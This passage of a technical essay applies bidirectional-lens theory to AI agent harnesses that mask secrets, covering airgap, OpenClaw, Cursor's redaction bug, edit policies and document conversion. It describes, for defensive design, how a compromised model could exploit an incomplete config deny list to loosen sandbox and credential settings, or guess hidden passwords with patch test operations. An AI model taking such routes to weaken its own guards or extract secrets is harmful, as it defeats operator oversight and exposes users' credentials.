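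The client received an error message with an instruction to set an explicit value instead of the sentinel. That suited the feature's intended users, who edit settings in a web page and can usually look up a token. An agent that has never seen the token would have to ask the user for it, which would put the secret into the conversation. An error written for agents should offer a way to rename the account without the token.

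The same code matched list items by position, so deleting `db1` from the list of databases would shift the passwords as described above, without raising an error. This follows from the code and is not a reported incident. If the agent instead inserted a new database with its own password at the top, the old entries would move down, and `db3` would become the fourth item, with no counterpart in the old list. The server would find no password for it and reject the write with an error.

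One version of OpenClaw's tests allowed a sentinel in a bare list of secrets to stay in the settings as ordinary text if it matched nothing. A later version rejects any write that would leave a sentinel in the settings. This final check is easy to add to any harness that uses a fixed, distinctive placeholder, and it would stop airgap's rename from saving the mask. It wouldn't catch the shifted passwords, because every sentinel has been replaced with a real value by then.

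The project has since made its lists harder to damage. According to OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)*, a partial update matches list items by `id` when they have stable ids. The server rejects an update that would remove items from a list unless the client names that list in a separate field, `replacePaths`. The documentation mentions that secrets are restored but doesn't explain how the server matches them to items in lists without ids. If it still matches them by position, removing an item would give the items after it the wrong passwords, even when the client has named the list in `replacePaths`.

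OpenClaw's *Config* describes a more thorough change to the list of agents. The old format identified each agent by its position, as in `agents.list[0]`. The new one uses a name, as in `agents.entries.main`, so deleting one entry no longer changes the paths to the others.

### Matching by position, key or similarity

Researchers call this pairing of old and new pieces alignment. Foster and several colleagues studied it because ordinary lenses handled lists badly. In one of their examples, the view of a list of composers shows names and nationalities but not dates. If a user reorders the names, a lens that matches entries by position gives the composers one another's dates.

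Their answer, published in 2008, was the dictionary lens. The programmer marks which parts of a file are separate pieces and which text in each piece is its key. For the database file, each entry would be a piece and its host name the key. `Put` then works as follows:

1. Split the old source into pieces and file the hidden part of each under its key.
2. For each piece of the edited view, look up its key and take the first hidden part still filed there.
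3. If nothing remains under that key, use a default.

After the agent deletes `db1`, a dictionary lens looks up `db2` by its key and restores `swordfish` to it, whatever its new position in the list. Reordering the entries is harmless too. If two entries share a key, the lens stores both hidden parts and restores them in order. With the duplicate `DB_PASS` lines, it would restore `hunter2` to the first and `swordfish` to the second.

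However, the lookup fails if the agent renames a key. If the agent changes the host `db1` to `db1.internal`, for example, the entry gets the default password. The merge in airgap has the same weakness, but its default is the mask text. Unlike Foster's lenses, a harness may refuse an edit, so it can return an error at the third step instead of using the default.

In 2010 Foster and other colleagues went further with matching lenses, which separate the pairing from the rest of `put`. One step pairs pieces of the old view with pieces of the new one, and the next gives each paired piece of the new view its partner's hidden content. The programmer can choose to pair pieces by position, by key, or by finding the pairs that differ least overall.

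The choice of matching method matters even for the three-line file. In the table below, matching by position counts placeholders from the top. Matching by similarity compares the visible text and uses each old line at most once.

| What the user wanted | By position | By key | By similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `DB_PASS` to `DATABASE_PASSWORD` | Correct | Finds no value | Correct |
| Put the `DB_PASS` line first | Exchanges the credentials | Correct | Correct |
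| Delete the `API_KEY` line | Sets `DB_PASS` to `s3cr3t` | Correct | Correct |
| Replace `DB_PASS` with `SMTP_PASS`, a mail password to fill in later | Reuses `hunter2` | Finds no value, which is correct | Reuses `hunter2` |

Similarity looks best until the last row. Turning `DB_PASS` into the unrelated setting `SMTP_PASS` takes four single-character changes, while turning it into its new name, `DATABASE_PASSWORD`, takes ten. A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this, because any threshold on this measure that accepts the real rename also gives the database password to the mail program.

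Matching by key fails more safely, since the harness can at least detect a missing key. But it needs a key that identifies an item and rarely changes. A host name is a fair choice, and an `id` field that exists only for this purpose is better. The method can't be used on a list of bare tokens, which has no keys.

Even a perfect pairing can give the wrong result when the agent changes something next to the hidden value. Suppose the file also has a line `DB_HOST=db1`, and the agent changes it to `DB_HOST=db2`. All three methods keep `hunter2` as the password. That is correct if the user moved the same database to another machine, but wrong if `db2` is a different database with its own password. Because the placeholder hasn't changed, nothing in the text shows that the password should be checked.

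### What to do when the text isn't enough

One policy, in the spirit of Keller's criteria for database updates, is to pick the new source that differs least from the old one. For the rename, this changes the name and keeps `hunter2`, which is better than airgap's result. For the list, it deletes the whole `db1` entry, because that is a smaller change than rewriting two host names and deleting the last entry, so the remaining passwords stay with their hosts. The policy works without asking any questions, and its results usually match common sense.

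Its weakness is that it counts keeping a secret as a small change even when the secret goes somewhere new, so it would give `hunter2` to the mail program. The danger is clearer in an `.npmrc` file, where the name of each credential includes the address of the server that receives it. If an agent changes that address and leaves the placeholder, choosing the smallest change would send the old server's token to the new server. airgap instead finds no credential under the new address and saves the mask, so the login fails but the token doesn't reach a server it wasn't meant for. airgap's rule loses a password in `.env` but is fairly sensible in `.npmrc`, although an error would be better in both.

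A fixed rule, such as "match by name", is easier to predict. Developers can test it and explain it in the harness's description of its editing tool. An agent that knows that renaming a masked key discards its value can avoid the rename. But a tool that presents an ordinary file and adds nothing to the program's output, as airgap does, leaves the agent to assume that a rename works as usual.

If the harness can't match a placeholder to a hidden value, refusing the edit protects the file, but the agent needs an error that explains the problem. A harness with its own editing tool can return that explanation in a full sentence, while a layer in the file system can return only a standard error code. For malformed text, airgap returns a general input/output error, which an agent might well take for a disk fault if it had just made a rename.

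A harness also can't refuse an ambiguous edit unless it detects the ambiguity, which it won't do if its matching method always finds a value for each placeholder. When OpenClaw's original code shifted the passwords in a list, every placeholder had an old value at its position, so the code had no reason to reject the edit. A harness could catch this by matching placeholders to values twice, once by position and once by key, and saving only if the results agree. Changing the port would pass this check, but renaming `DB_PASS` or deleting `db1` from the list would fail. Some of these refusals would be unnecessary, because matching by key gives the right answer after a deletion. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often agents delete entries and how much damage a wrong password would do.

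The remaining option is to ask the agent, since it made the edit. If `DB_PASS` disappears and `DATABASE_PASSWORD` appears, the harness could ask whether the agent renamed the setting or added a new one. The agent can answer in one word without knowing the password. The answer is less useful if an attacker may be controlling the agent, or if the agent doesn't know what the user wants.

The user can answer those harder questions, but may not be there. OpenClaw's repair program handles one such case. An older version could remove a setting that records which agent owns a store of conversations. The repair program can find the old value in a backup, but it can't determine whether somebody removed the setting on purpose, so it restores the value only after the user confirms. When it runs unattended, it prints the recovery command and leaves the decision for later. This is a good model for questions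 about the user's intentions, but asking about every edit would soon train people to click "yes" without reading.

Setting the policy when the view is defined, as Keller does, can reduce the number of questions. The designer of a mask for `.env` files could decide in advance that a rename keeps the value, while the designer of a mask for `.npmrc` could decide that it doesn't. A pairing method can't settle whether an agent may delete hidden items at all, because that is a matter of permission.

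### Commands that state the change

Most of the ambiguity arises because `put` receives only the finished text, not the steps that produced it. The harness can instead get those steps from the agent and apply them to the source.

JSON Patch is a standard format for such steps. OpenSearch, a search engine, accepts it for changes to its configuration, and its documentation lists six operations: add, remove, replace, move, copy and test. With the settings in JSON form, renaming the password takes one instruction:

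```
{"op": "move", "from": "/DB_PASS", "path": "/DATABASE_PASSWORD"}
```

The harness finds `DB_PASS` in the source and moves its value to the new name. It doesn't need to compare texts or restore a placeholder, and the agent never handles the password. The other cases have commands too:

| What the user wants | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share the password with the test database | Copy `DB_PASS` to `TEST_DB_PASS` | Both settings hold `hunter2` |
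| Reserve a setting for a new password | Add `TEST_DB_PASS` with an empty value | `DB_PASS` still holds `hunter2` |
| Exchange the two credentials | Move `API_KEY` to a temporary name, `DB_PASS` to `API_KEY`, and the temporary name to `DB_PASS` | `API_KEY` holds `hunter2` and `DB_PASS` holds `s3cr3t` |
| Change the port | Replace the value of `PORT` with 9090 | Both credentials stay as they were |

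The exchange shows the gain most clearly. The masked settings have the same names and placeholders before and after it, so a program that compared the two views would find no change to save, but the three moves still change the source correctly.

OpenClaw's partial updates use a simpler format, JSON merge patch, which can set and delete values but cannot move them. The client sends the fields it wants to change and uses `null` to delete one. To rename a masked field, an agent has to delete the old name and send the sentinel under the new one, which again leaves it unclear what the sentinel stands for.

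OpenClaw does remove another ambiguity with explicit options. An agent that sets the collection of permitted models to a single model may mean to add that model or to remove all the others. According to OpenClaw's documentation, `--merge` adds entries to the collection and `--replace` overwrites the whole collection with the new value. For several collections that often contain a user's own entries, the program rejects a change that would remove existing entries unless the command includes `--replace`.

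Commands can still point to the wrong item if they use positions. JSON Patch applies its operations in order, so each one refers to the list as the previous one left it. Suppose an agent wants to remove `db1` and `db2`, which are items 0 and 1 of the database list, and sends `remove /databases/0` followed by `remove /databases/1`. After the first removal, item 1 is `db3`, so the harness deletes `db3` and leaves `db2` in the file. As with offsets, working from the end avoids this, and so does giving each item a name, as OpenClaw did for its agents.

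The test operation, a form of compare-and-set, checks that a field has a given value before the other operations go ahead. An agent could use it to check guesses at a hidden password one by one, so a harness should refuse tests on hidden fields.

An agent can still give the wrong command, such as moving the hidden value of `DB_PASS` to `SMTP_PASS` because it misunderstood the request. But the harness can log that move accurately, so a reviewer can see the mistake without seeing the password. If the agent submitted edited text instead of a command, the log would show only that one masked line replaced another.

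Agents that can run shell commands will still edit files as plain text, with `sed` or a short script, whatever tools the harness provides. For those edits, the harness can only compare the text before and after the edit. If the comparison doesn't show what should happen to a hidden value, the harness can refuse to save and name the command that would make the change, for example "to rename DB_PASS and keep its value, use move".

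## Protecting hidden content from being overwritten or deleted

An edit can destroy hidden content even when the edit's meaning is obvious. *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, the 2026 report mentioned earlier, describes cloud agents that changed lines unrelated to their tasks. The user had stored some environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) in Cursor, and the agents replaced their values with `[REDACTED]` in files that contained them. The user first suspected GitHub's secret scanning, but it was switched off.

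A Cursor employee thought the most likely cause was how Cursor masks secrets. The user had classified a variable as "Redacted", and Cursor strips the values of such variables from everything the model can see, including file contents and tool outputs. The model therefore read `[REDACTED]` where the file had a real value, and could write that text back to the file.

As a workaround, the staff member suggested marking only real secrets, such as API keys and passwords, as "Redacted". Ordinary settings such as `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION` could have the normal classification, which Cursor still encrypts but doesn't mask. The user agreed that the variable hadn't needed masking, but pointed out that the bug remained for secrets that a file contains on purpose. The staff member accepted that agents shouldn't overwrite existing code even in that case, and later wrote, "This should be fixed now!", without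 explaining what Cursor had changed.

### How an ordinary setting came to be masked

Cursor's mask looked for values wherever they occurred. `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION` tells programs which of Amazon's data-centre regions to use, and a typical value is `us-east-1`. Suppose a project contains these lines:

```
REGIONS = ["us-east-1", "eu-west-1"]
BUCKET_URL = "https://s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com"
```

If the user has classified `us-east-1` as a secret, the agent sees:

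```
REGIONS = ["[REDACTED]", "eu-west-1"]
BUCKET_URL = "https://s3.[REDACTED].amazonaws.com"
```

Neither line contains a secret or mentions the variable, but if the agent retypes the first line to add a third region, the program loses its main region. Short, common values do the most harm. For example, a "secret" with the value `true` would mask that word in every file the agent opened.

Matching by value still makes sense because a real key is dangerous wherever it appears, including in a comment or a log, and a long random key almost never matches anything by accident. Matching by field name also causes false alarms. OpenClaw's rule for names containing "token" also matched `maxTokens`, an ordinary limit on the length of a model's output, until *fix(config): avoid redacting maxTokens-like fields* corrected it. Redacting a field like this can make the whole settings file invalid, because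 it puts a text placeholder where a number should be.

Cursor now calls masked values "Runtime Secrets", and its documentation recommends plain environment variables for non-sensitive configuration such as flags and public URLs. This leaves fewer masked lines for an agent to damage, but write-back still has to work for those that remain. Cursor's commit masking also has to leave unedited lines alone, as the user who reported the bug suggested. Otherwise it can insert `[REDACTED]` into the repository even after write-back has restored the right value to the file.

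### Whole-file rewrites and small patches

The damage a careless put can do depends on how much text the agent sends back. Suppose a file has forty masked values and the agent needs to change one visible setting. If the agent returns the whole file, a put that saves the text as is destroys all forty values. A patch that replaces only the line with the setting leaves them untouched. Patches also make accidental deletions less likely, because a patch can delete only lines within the range it replaces.

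Models often rewrite more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Half of these minimal repairs required changing a single token, and none touched more than two lines. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and conversions that no test required. Other models inserted as few as two lines.

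Zhu and colleagues found that unneeded changes averaged 19.5% of the code's length in tokens across 50 combinations of model and settings. When they asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the figure fell to 13.1% and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. In a blind audit of 100 large rewrites, about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

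These functions averaged only ten lines and had no masked values, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But the newest releases in the study didn't always edit less than their predecessors, and neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably made edits smaller. An instruction to preserve the original is worth including, but it isn't reliable enough to protect a password.

Giving the agent an editing tool doesn't guarantee small edits. In the document tests by Laban and colleagues, models with tools still tended to write files out rather than change them with a short program. GPT-5.4 used code execution 45% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1, so this tendency may weaken as models improve.

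### Why put cannot accept every edit and keep everything hidden

A correct put would have prevented the damage in Cursor's case, because the agent had no reason to change the masked values. Some edits cause a conflict that no put can resolve. Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic studied this in *Updatable Security Views*, published in 2009, using a shared calendar as their example. The calendar below is modelled on theirs, with an asterisk marking each private entry:

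```
*08:30 Doctor (Clinic)
 12:15 Seminar (Room 4)
*15:00 Interview (Cafe)
```

A colleague can see when the owner is free but can't see the private details or any of the places:

```
08:30 BUSY
12:15 Seminar
15:00 BUSY
```

The colleague can also edit this view. If they add a meeting at 16:00, `put` can add it to the real calendar with the place marked as unknown. A problem arises if they delete the 15:00 entry to make room for something else.

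The owner might want three things from this arrangement:

1. The view hides private data, such as the fact that the 15:00 entry is an interview.
2. Put accepts every edit of the view, and the next read shows the edited view, as PutGet requires.
3. All hidden data survives every edit.

The second condition requires put to return a calendar whose view has no entry at 15:00. Every entry in the real calendar produces a line in the view, so the new calendar can't have an entry at 15:00 either. Removing the entry also deletes its hidden text, "Interview (Cafe)", which violates the third condition. Put could keep the entry, but then the colleague would see BUSY at 15:00 again and the edit would have no effect. Showing the colleague the interview would let them decide whether to delete it, but would violate the first condition. To keep the data hidden, the owner has to either forbid some edits or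 accept that some hidden data may be lost.

All three conditions can hold together if every possible hidden part fits with every possible view. For example, if the calendar file ended with a block of private notes that the view left out entirely, the colleague could edit everything else and `put` could copy the notes across unchanged. The three-line file has the same conflict as the original calendar, because a view without the `DB_PASS` line leaves no place for `hunter2`.

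A designer can sometimes create a place to keep hidden content, so that put can accept a deletion without losing anything. Put could move deleted entries to a hidden section at the end of the calendar, or turn the password line into a comment that the mask hides completely. But every program that reads the file then has to ignore the hidden section, and the file keeps secrets that the user may have wanted to remove.

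A backup outside the file is usually more practical. The editing tool described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* keeps a backup for undoing edits. A backup doesn't stop an edit from removing a hidden value, but it lets the user recover the value. In a harness that masks secrets, the backup contains the unmasked values, so the agent must not be able to read it.

### Endorsed and tainted text

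Ordinary lenses resolve the conflict by letting put lose hidden data, while a put that holds a complement constant rejects some edits. Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic let the owner choose between these behaviors for each part of the data. The owner marks each region of the source and the view as endorsed if it must stay intact, or tainted if an untrusted person may change it. For example, the owner could endorse the private entries in the source and the BUSY lines in the view, and leave the public entries tainted.

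Write a ≈ b when two texts have the same endorsed parts, whatever their tainted parts contain. The strengthened GetPut law is:

```
if v ≈ get(s), then put(v, s) ≈ s
```

If an edit does not change the endorsed parts of the view, `put` must not change the endorsed parts of the source. The ordinary GetPut law is the special case in which everything is endorsed, since ≈ then means that the two texts are identical. The stronger law still protects the private entries after a colleague has changed the public ones.

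The law's guarantee doesn't cover an edit that changes endorsed text, so before accepting a write, the owner compares the endorsed parts of the old view with those of the edited view. If they match, put goes ahead; otherwise the owner rejects the write and the source stays as it was. This check uses only the two views, both of which the editor has seen, so a refusal based on it reveals nothing about the hidden data, although some other refusals do.

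Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic consider two policies, one that endorses the private entries and one that leaves them tainted. On the three-line file, the first would endorse the two credential lines, including their names, and leave the remaining line tainted. The second would leave the whole file tainted.

| Edit | Credential lines endorsed | Whole file tainted |
|---|---|---|
| Change the port to 9090 | Accepted, and both credentials survive | Accepted, but the law doesn't protect the credentials |
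| Add the line `REGION=eu` | Accepted, and both credentials survive | Accepted, but the law doesn't protect the credentials |
| Delete the `DB_PASS` line | Refused | Accepted, and `hunter2` is lost |
| Rename `DB_PASS` to `DATABASE_PASSWORD` | Refused | Accepted, and the result depends on how put matches placeholders |
| Replace the password's placeholder with `swordfish` | Refused | Accepted, if put allows new values, and `hunter2` is lost |

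For the port edit under the first policy, the harness removes the tainted line from both views. What remains is the same two lines each time:

```
API_KEY=[HIDDEN]
DB_PASS=[HIDDEN]
```

The edit passes the check, so the law requires `put` to preserve `s3cr3t` and `hunter2`. This rules out the two earlier examples, in which `put` overwrites the credentials with `changeme` or swaps them.

The policy also has to cover new lines that affect old ones. Suppose the agent leaves the password line alone but adds `DB_PASS=changeme` at the end of the file. A program that uses the last value it finds will ignore the original line. A policy that protects only the original position allows the edit. If the policy classifies lines by name, the new line also counts as endorsed text, and the comparison finds a third endorsed line.

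Checking the view would not have caught Cursor's problem, because the old and edited views both had `[REDACTED]` in the same place, so their endorsed parts matched. But put still changed the source, which broke the law. Foster, Pierce and Zdancewic avoid this by designing a language for text transformations whose type checker verifies the law before a program runs. A harness in an ordinary programming language can instead check each write by comparing the endorsed parts of the old and new sources before saving the new one. In Cursor's case, it would have found `us-east-1` in the old source and `[REDACTED]` in the new one.

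OpenClaw's check for leftover placeholders is simpler, but it can raise a false alarm when a project legitimately contains the placeholder text, such as in the code of a logging program that masks secrets. Comparing the sources avoids this problem.

### Who decides what an agent may change

In the calendar, the owner decides what to endorse. With an agent, the user, the harness developer, or the agent itself could decide. Letting the agent decide would not protect the password if an attacker controls the agent, because the attacker could mark the password as tainted and then delete it.

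Users make mistakes too, as the masked region name shows. But the Cursor user was choosing what the agent could see, which is a different question from what it may change. The two choices can combine in any way:

| | Agent may change it | Agent may not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | `PORT` | `DB_HOST`, since the program sends the password to that server |
| Hidden | A session key that the program can regenerate | `DB_PASS` |

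A sensible default is for the harness to protect every value it masks. It already knows which values these are, so newly masked values are protected automatically. Protecting visible settings such as `DB_HOST` requires a separate list that someone has to keep up to date.

An OpenClaw agent can change the program's own settings through a tool. A guard was supposed to stop it from changing settings that only the human operator should control, using a deny list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) reports that the list became incomplete as the program gained settings. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore make lasting changes to how OpenClaw ran commands, secured its network connections and forwarded credentials. The advisory, published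 in May, describes a weakness, not a known attack. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) classifies the weakness under CWE-184, the standard category for incomplete lists of forbidden inputs.

The developers had already extended the deny list once. An April advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026), reported that the guard missed several protected settings, including those for the agent's sandbox and for filesystem security. Version 2026.4.20 covered these, as well as settings for individual agents and changes to items within lists. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the deny list with an allow list. The agent may now change only a few settings for prompts and models, along with rules about when it responds to mentions. The guard rejects any other change before the request reaches the server.

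Deny lists and allow lists differ mainly in what happens when somebody forgets to update them. A deny list leaves a new setting open to the agent until a developer protects it, and nobody may notice until it causes harm. With an allow list, the agent can't touch the new setting until a developer opens it. If the agent needs it, the edit fails and the user can report the problem, which is inconvenient but much easier to repair than a lost credential.

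An allow list can still go wrong if its entries are too broad. Suppose it permits changes to every setting in a group called `models`, and a later version adds an API key to that group. The agent automatically gets permission to change the key. Listing individual settings avoids this but takes more maintenance. The work is manageable for a program with a fixed set of settings, such as OpenClaw. But an `.env` file can contain any names a project's developers choose, so a general-purpose harness can't list the safe ones in advance. Endorsing whatever the mask hides is a more realistic starting point for such a harness, and the user can add names such as `DB_HOST`.

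A harness should also keep its list somewhere the agent can't write. Some of the settings exposed in OpenClaw controlled the operator's policies, so a compromised model could have loosened the rules as well as broken them.

A user may want an agent to delete a hidden value, such as an obsolete database password. The harness usually has access only to the agent's edit, so it can't tell whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent misunderstood. It can ask the user directly whether to delete `DB_PASS` and lose its value, then permit only that deletion. The API key stays protected, as does any password later added under the same name. Because the question is about a single named setting, the user can answer it without reading the whole edit.

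### How much useful work remains

If the harness blocks edits to protected text, an agent's usefulness depends largely on how often its tasks require them. In the three-line file, an agent can change the port, add settings and write comments without touching either credential. It has to ask for help to rename, replace or delete a credential, though explicit commands such as "move" can handle the rename if the user allows it.

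Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that models can keep edits small without losing accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 had a high success rate and made small changes, and most of the other models repaired more functions when asked to preserve the code. However, the planted bugs were small by design, so the tests don't show how many real tasks a small patch can solve.

*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) tested a harness that enforces the limit when a model edits scientific manuscripts. The model could replace a single range of at most 40 lines, and the harness saved the result only if the document still compiled and every citation and experimental number appeared in approved records. Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short articles and gave the model qwen3.7-plus one attempt at each of the 192 repairs.

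The harness accepted 75% of the patches. All 48 refusals involved two kinds of fault. In these cases, the model tried to delete a line by sending an empty replacement, which the editing tool didn't allow. After Yang added an instruction to comment the line out instead, the harness accepted every patch, and the model fixed about 85% of the 192 faults, up from about 70%. The constraint had caused little of the trouble, since the model mostly lacked a permitted way to delete a line.

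Yang also reports that whole-section rewriting changed an unrelated line in every case, but a script produced those rewrites and changed the line on purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often a model would do so. In the first run with the model, about 6% of accepted small patches also failed to preserve an unrelated sentence about the number of layers in a neural network. Limiting the size of an edit puts less text at risk, but the harness still has to compare the protected parts before and after the edit.

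A masking harness shouldn't copy PatchWrite's fallback, which rewrites the whole section when it can't use the model's patch so that the job still finishes. Yang acknowledges that this brings back the risk of unrelated changes. In a masked configuration file, a refused edit to one credential would trigger a rewrite that put all of them at risk. A safer harness would leave the file unchanged and return an error such as "DB_PASS is protected; you can edit the other lines, or ask the user to approve this change".

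## Files that were converted, truncated or summarised

A mask hides a few chosen values, and the harness can keep a list of them. Many other views hide content only because the file is too long or in a format that a model can't read. Usually nobody has listed what such a view leaves out, and the missing part may be most of the file. The kind of view determines what `put` needs in order to write an edit back:

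| View | Example | What the agent can't see | What `put` needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible conversion | Windows line endings shown as plain newlines | The original line endings | The rule for restoring them |
| Conversion that loses inessential detail | A settings file without its comments | Comments and blank lines | The old file, if anyone wants them back |
| Conversion that loses meaning | A Word document shown as Markdown | Colours, comments, tracked changes | The old file, and a way to match its parts to the edited text |
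| Truncation | The first 800 lines of a 2,000-line file | The last 1,200 lines | The old file, and the place where the view stopped |
| Summary | A program module shown as a list of its functions | The code inside the functions | The exact text of the change, which the summary can't supply |

### Git's test for line endings

The three-line example file has 41 bytes with plain newlines and 44 with Windows line endings, which add a carriage return to each line. A harness can remove the carriage returns for the view and add them back on saving, which restores all 44 bytes. But if only the second line ends in a plain newline, the file has 43 bytes, and the same procedure saves it with 44 because it adds a carriage return to that line too.

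Git, the program that most software projects use to record versions of their files, routinely makes this kind of conversion. It can store text files with plain newlines and write them to disk with the line endings each user prefers. Users can also supply their own conversion programs, a "clean" filter that runs when a file goes into Git's storage and a "smudge" filter that runs when it comes out.

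Git's `core.safecrlf` setting guards against line-ending conversions that can't be reversed. When it is on, Git checks whether storing a file and checking it out again would reproduce the original. If not, Git rejects the file or, if the user prefers, only prints a warning. According to the developers' notes on the change, removing carriage returns tidies a text file with mixed line endings but corrupts an image that happens to contain the same bytes, and Git can't always tell which kind of file it is handling. The damage is easy to miss because the user's own copy stays intact right after the commit.

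A harness can run a literal version of this test before it lets an agent edit a converted file:

1. Compute the view of the source.
2. Pass the unedited view to `put`.
3. Compare the result with the source, byte for byte.
4. If they differ, make the file read-only or warn the user.

This checks GetPut on one real file without a model. A `put` that returns the old source whenever the view is unchanged will always pass, so the harness should also make a small edit to a copy and check that nothing else changed.

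### Laws that hold up to an equivalence

Byte-for-byte equality is sometimes too strict. *Quotient Lenses* (Foster, Pilkiewicz and Pierce, 2008) gives the example of a database of composers viewed as lines such as `Jean Sibelius, 1865-1956`. If a user breaks a long line in two, PutGet requires the next read to show the same break, so `put` would have to store it in the database even though the break doesn't matter to anyone.

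Their solution is to let the programmer declare which differences don't matter. Write x ~ y when two texts differ only in those ways. The laws become:

```
GetPut:   put(get(s), s) ~ s
PutGet:   get(put(v, s)) ~ v
```

Equivalent inputs must also give equivalent outputs, so a line break can't affect what `put` does to the dates. If the programmer declares that every difference matters, ~ means "identical" and the laws become the ordinary ones.

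Choosing a weaker law would be riskier. An earlier language, X, required only that saving the new view unedited right after a write changes nothing. Foster and his co-authors point out that a `put` that ignores every edit and always writes the same fixed file obeys that law. That `put` fails the relaxed PutGet unless the programmer has declared all views equivalent.

To build a quotient lens, the programmer can add a pair of functions called a canonizer to an ordinary lens. `canonize` converts a source to a standard form, for example by removing extra spaces, and `choose` turns the standard form back into a file. If `put0` is the ordinary lens's `put`, which works only on standard forms, the combined function is:

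```
put(v, s) = choose(put0(v, canonize(s)))
```

`choose` receives only the standard form, not the old source, so it can't restore anything that `canonize` removed. Those details are lost on every write, even when the edit has nothing to do with them. Git's smudge filter has the same limitation because it works from what the clean filter stored. This is harmless for stray spaces, but it makes it important which versions of a file are treated as equivalent.

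### Who decided that comments are inessential?

airgap, the tool that masks `.env` files, shows what can happen when the choice is wrong. Suppose the file has some comments:

```
# Staging only. Ask Dana before changing the port.
API_KEY=s3cr3t

# DB_PASS=swordfish
DB_PASS=hunter2
PORT=8080
```

The agent's view contains only the three settings, with their values masked. If the agent saves that view without changing anything, the merge writes this file:

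```
API_KEY=s3cr3t
DB_PASS=hunter2
PORT=8080
```

The merge in airgap builds the new file from names and values alone, so it can't restore the comments. In the terms of quotient lenses, it treats two files as equivalent if a parser reads the same names and values from both. By that standard the save changed nothing, and it makes no difference to a service that reads the file, but Dana's colleagues would find the comments missing.

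The tool's developer made this choice. According to a note in the code, the view does not preserve comments, blank lines or formatting. One test checks that a comment disappears from the view, but no merge test starts with a file that contains a comment. The users who wrote the comments had no part in the decision, and they may not discover the rule until their comments are gone. The theory can't prevent this, because it allows any equivalence the programmer declares.

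Formatting can also affect how a program reads a file. In many `.env` files, single quotes make a dollar sign an ordinary character, as in `DB_PASS='pa$word'`. The merge puts quotation marks around a value only if it is empty or contains a space, a `#` or a quotation mark, so it writes `DB_PASS=pa$word`. A program that expands variables will then read `$word` as a variable, find none with that name, and try to log in with `pa`. This follows from the code and is not a reported incident. The two files aren't equivalent even by the tool's own standard, and the round-trip test would reveal the problem before the agent made any edit.

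Keeping comments out of the view makes sense because people often leave old passwords in them, as in the example. But the tool can hide comments and still keep them in the file. To do that, `put` would have to treat them as hidden content, start from the old source and change only the lines that the agent edited.

### A Word document shown as Markdown

Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings, bold and lists, and models handle it well. A Word document contains far more. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) describes it as a ZIP archive of linked files, with the main text in one and the styles, numbering and fonts in others. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) notes that it can also hold text that Word hides by default.

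Converters can drop formatting that carries meaning. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, collected real policy documents whose authors had marked certain requirements in red or with a highlighter. They asked a model to list the marked requirements and scored its answers from 0 to 1 with F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and false ones. On 76 documents, the model scored 0.690 when the view labelled the colours and highlights, 0.150 with the output of docling, a popular converter, and 0.075 with plain text.

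With docling's output, the model also named unmarked requirements about four times as often, because it guessed. Nearly all of the loss came from removing colour and highlighting, while removing bold, italics or strikethrough made almost no difference. About a third of the 6,460 documents that Zhao and colleagues scanned contained deliberate colour or highlighting, so the problem is common. An agent with such a view can't carry out a request to "update the requirements in red", because it can't see which ones are red.

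What an agent can see also varies between products. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question about comments in Word files correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost none right. These scores reflect both the view of the file and the model's skill.

Only some damage to a view can be repaired. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) compared converters on a 780-page PDF. One converter squeezed as many as 30 table rows into a single cell, which another program could in principle undo. A second converter separated the row labels from their figures, and no later step could match them up again.

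Tools that write changes back to Word differ mainly in where they keep what the view leaves out. The descriptions below are the developers' own:

- docwow's *Round-tripping to DOCX* describes a converter that puts Word's extra information inside the view, as attributes in HTML. The model has to read all of it and copy it accurately.
- An agent skill listed on SkillsMP, a marketplace for such add-ons, keeps comments, custom styles and the authors of tracked changes in a separate file. If that file goes missing, the rebuilt document has the right text but loses its comments and some of its styling.
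- Revise's *Word (.docx) Compatibility* describes an editor that keeps the original document, rewrites only the paragraphs that the user edited, and returns everything else byte for byte.
- UseJunior's *Convert DOCX to Markdown with an AI agent* describes a tool with no conversion back from Markdown. The agent reads the Markdown and then sends its edits to the original Word file.

All but the last have a `put` that starts from an edited view, and each stores a complement for it. Keeping the original is the safest, because nobody has to predict which details will matter. *Revise* still has to rebuild the paragraphs the user edits, and a paragraph may contain several runs, which are stretches of text with their own formatting. *HybridCUA* (2026) instructs agents to change the text of individual runs, because replacing a whole paragraph's text discards the formatting inside it. *CUA-Gym* (2026)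 similarly advises copying an existing spreadsheet and modifying the copy, so that print settings and other invisible properties survive.

### A long file cut off

A truncated view is easier to write back. If the agent sees the first 800 lines of a 2,000-line file, `put` can join the edited lines to the 1,200 that the agent didn't see, so no edit to the view can damage the rest. But if the harness saves the agent's text as the whole file, it deletes those 1,200 lines. This is especially easy to miss in a JSON file. The view stops in the middle of a list, and the agent may close the open brackets, which produces a valid file with most of its content gone.

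Even a correct `put` can break PutGet if the view always stops at line 800. If the agent adds five lines near the top, the next read still stops at line 800 and omits the last five lines of the old view. Those lines are still in the file, but the agent may conclude that its edit deleted them and add them again. The harness can avoid this by ending the view at the same text each time, even if that text's line number has changed.

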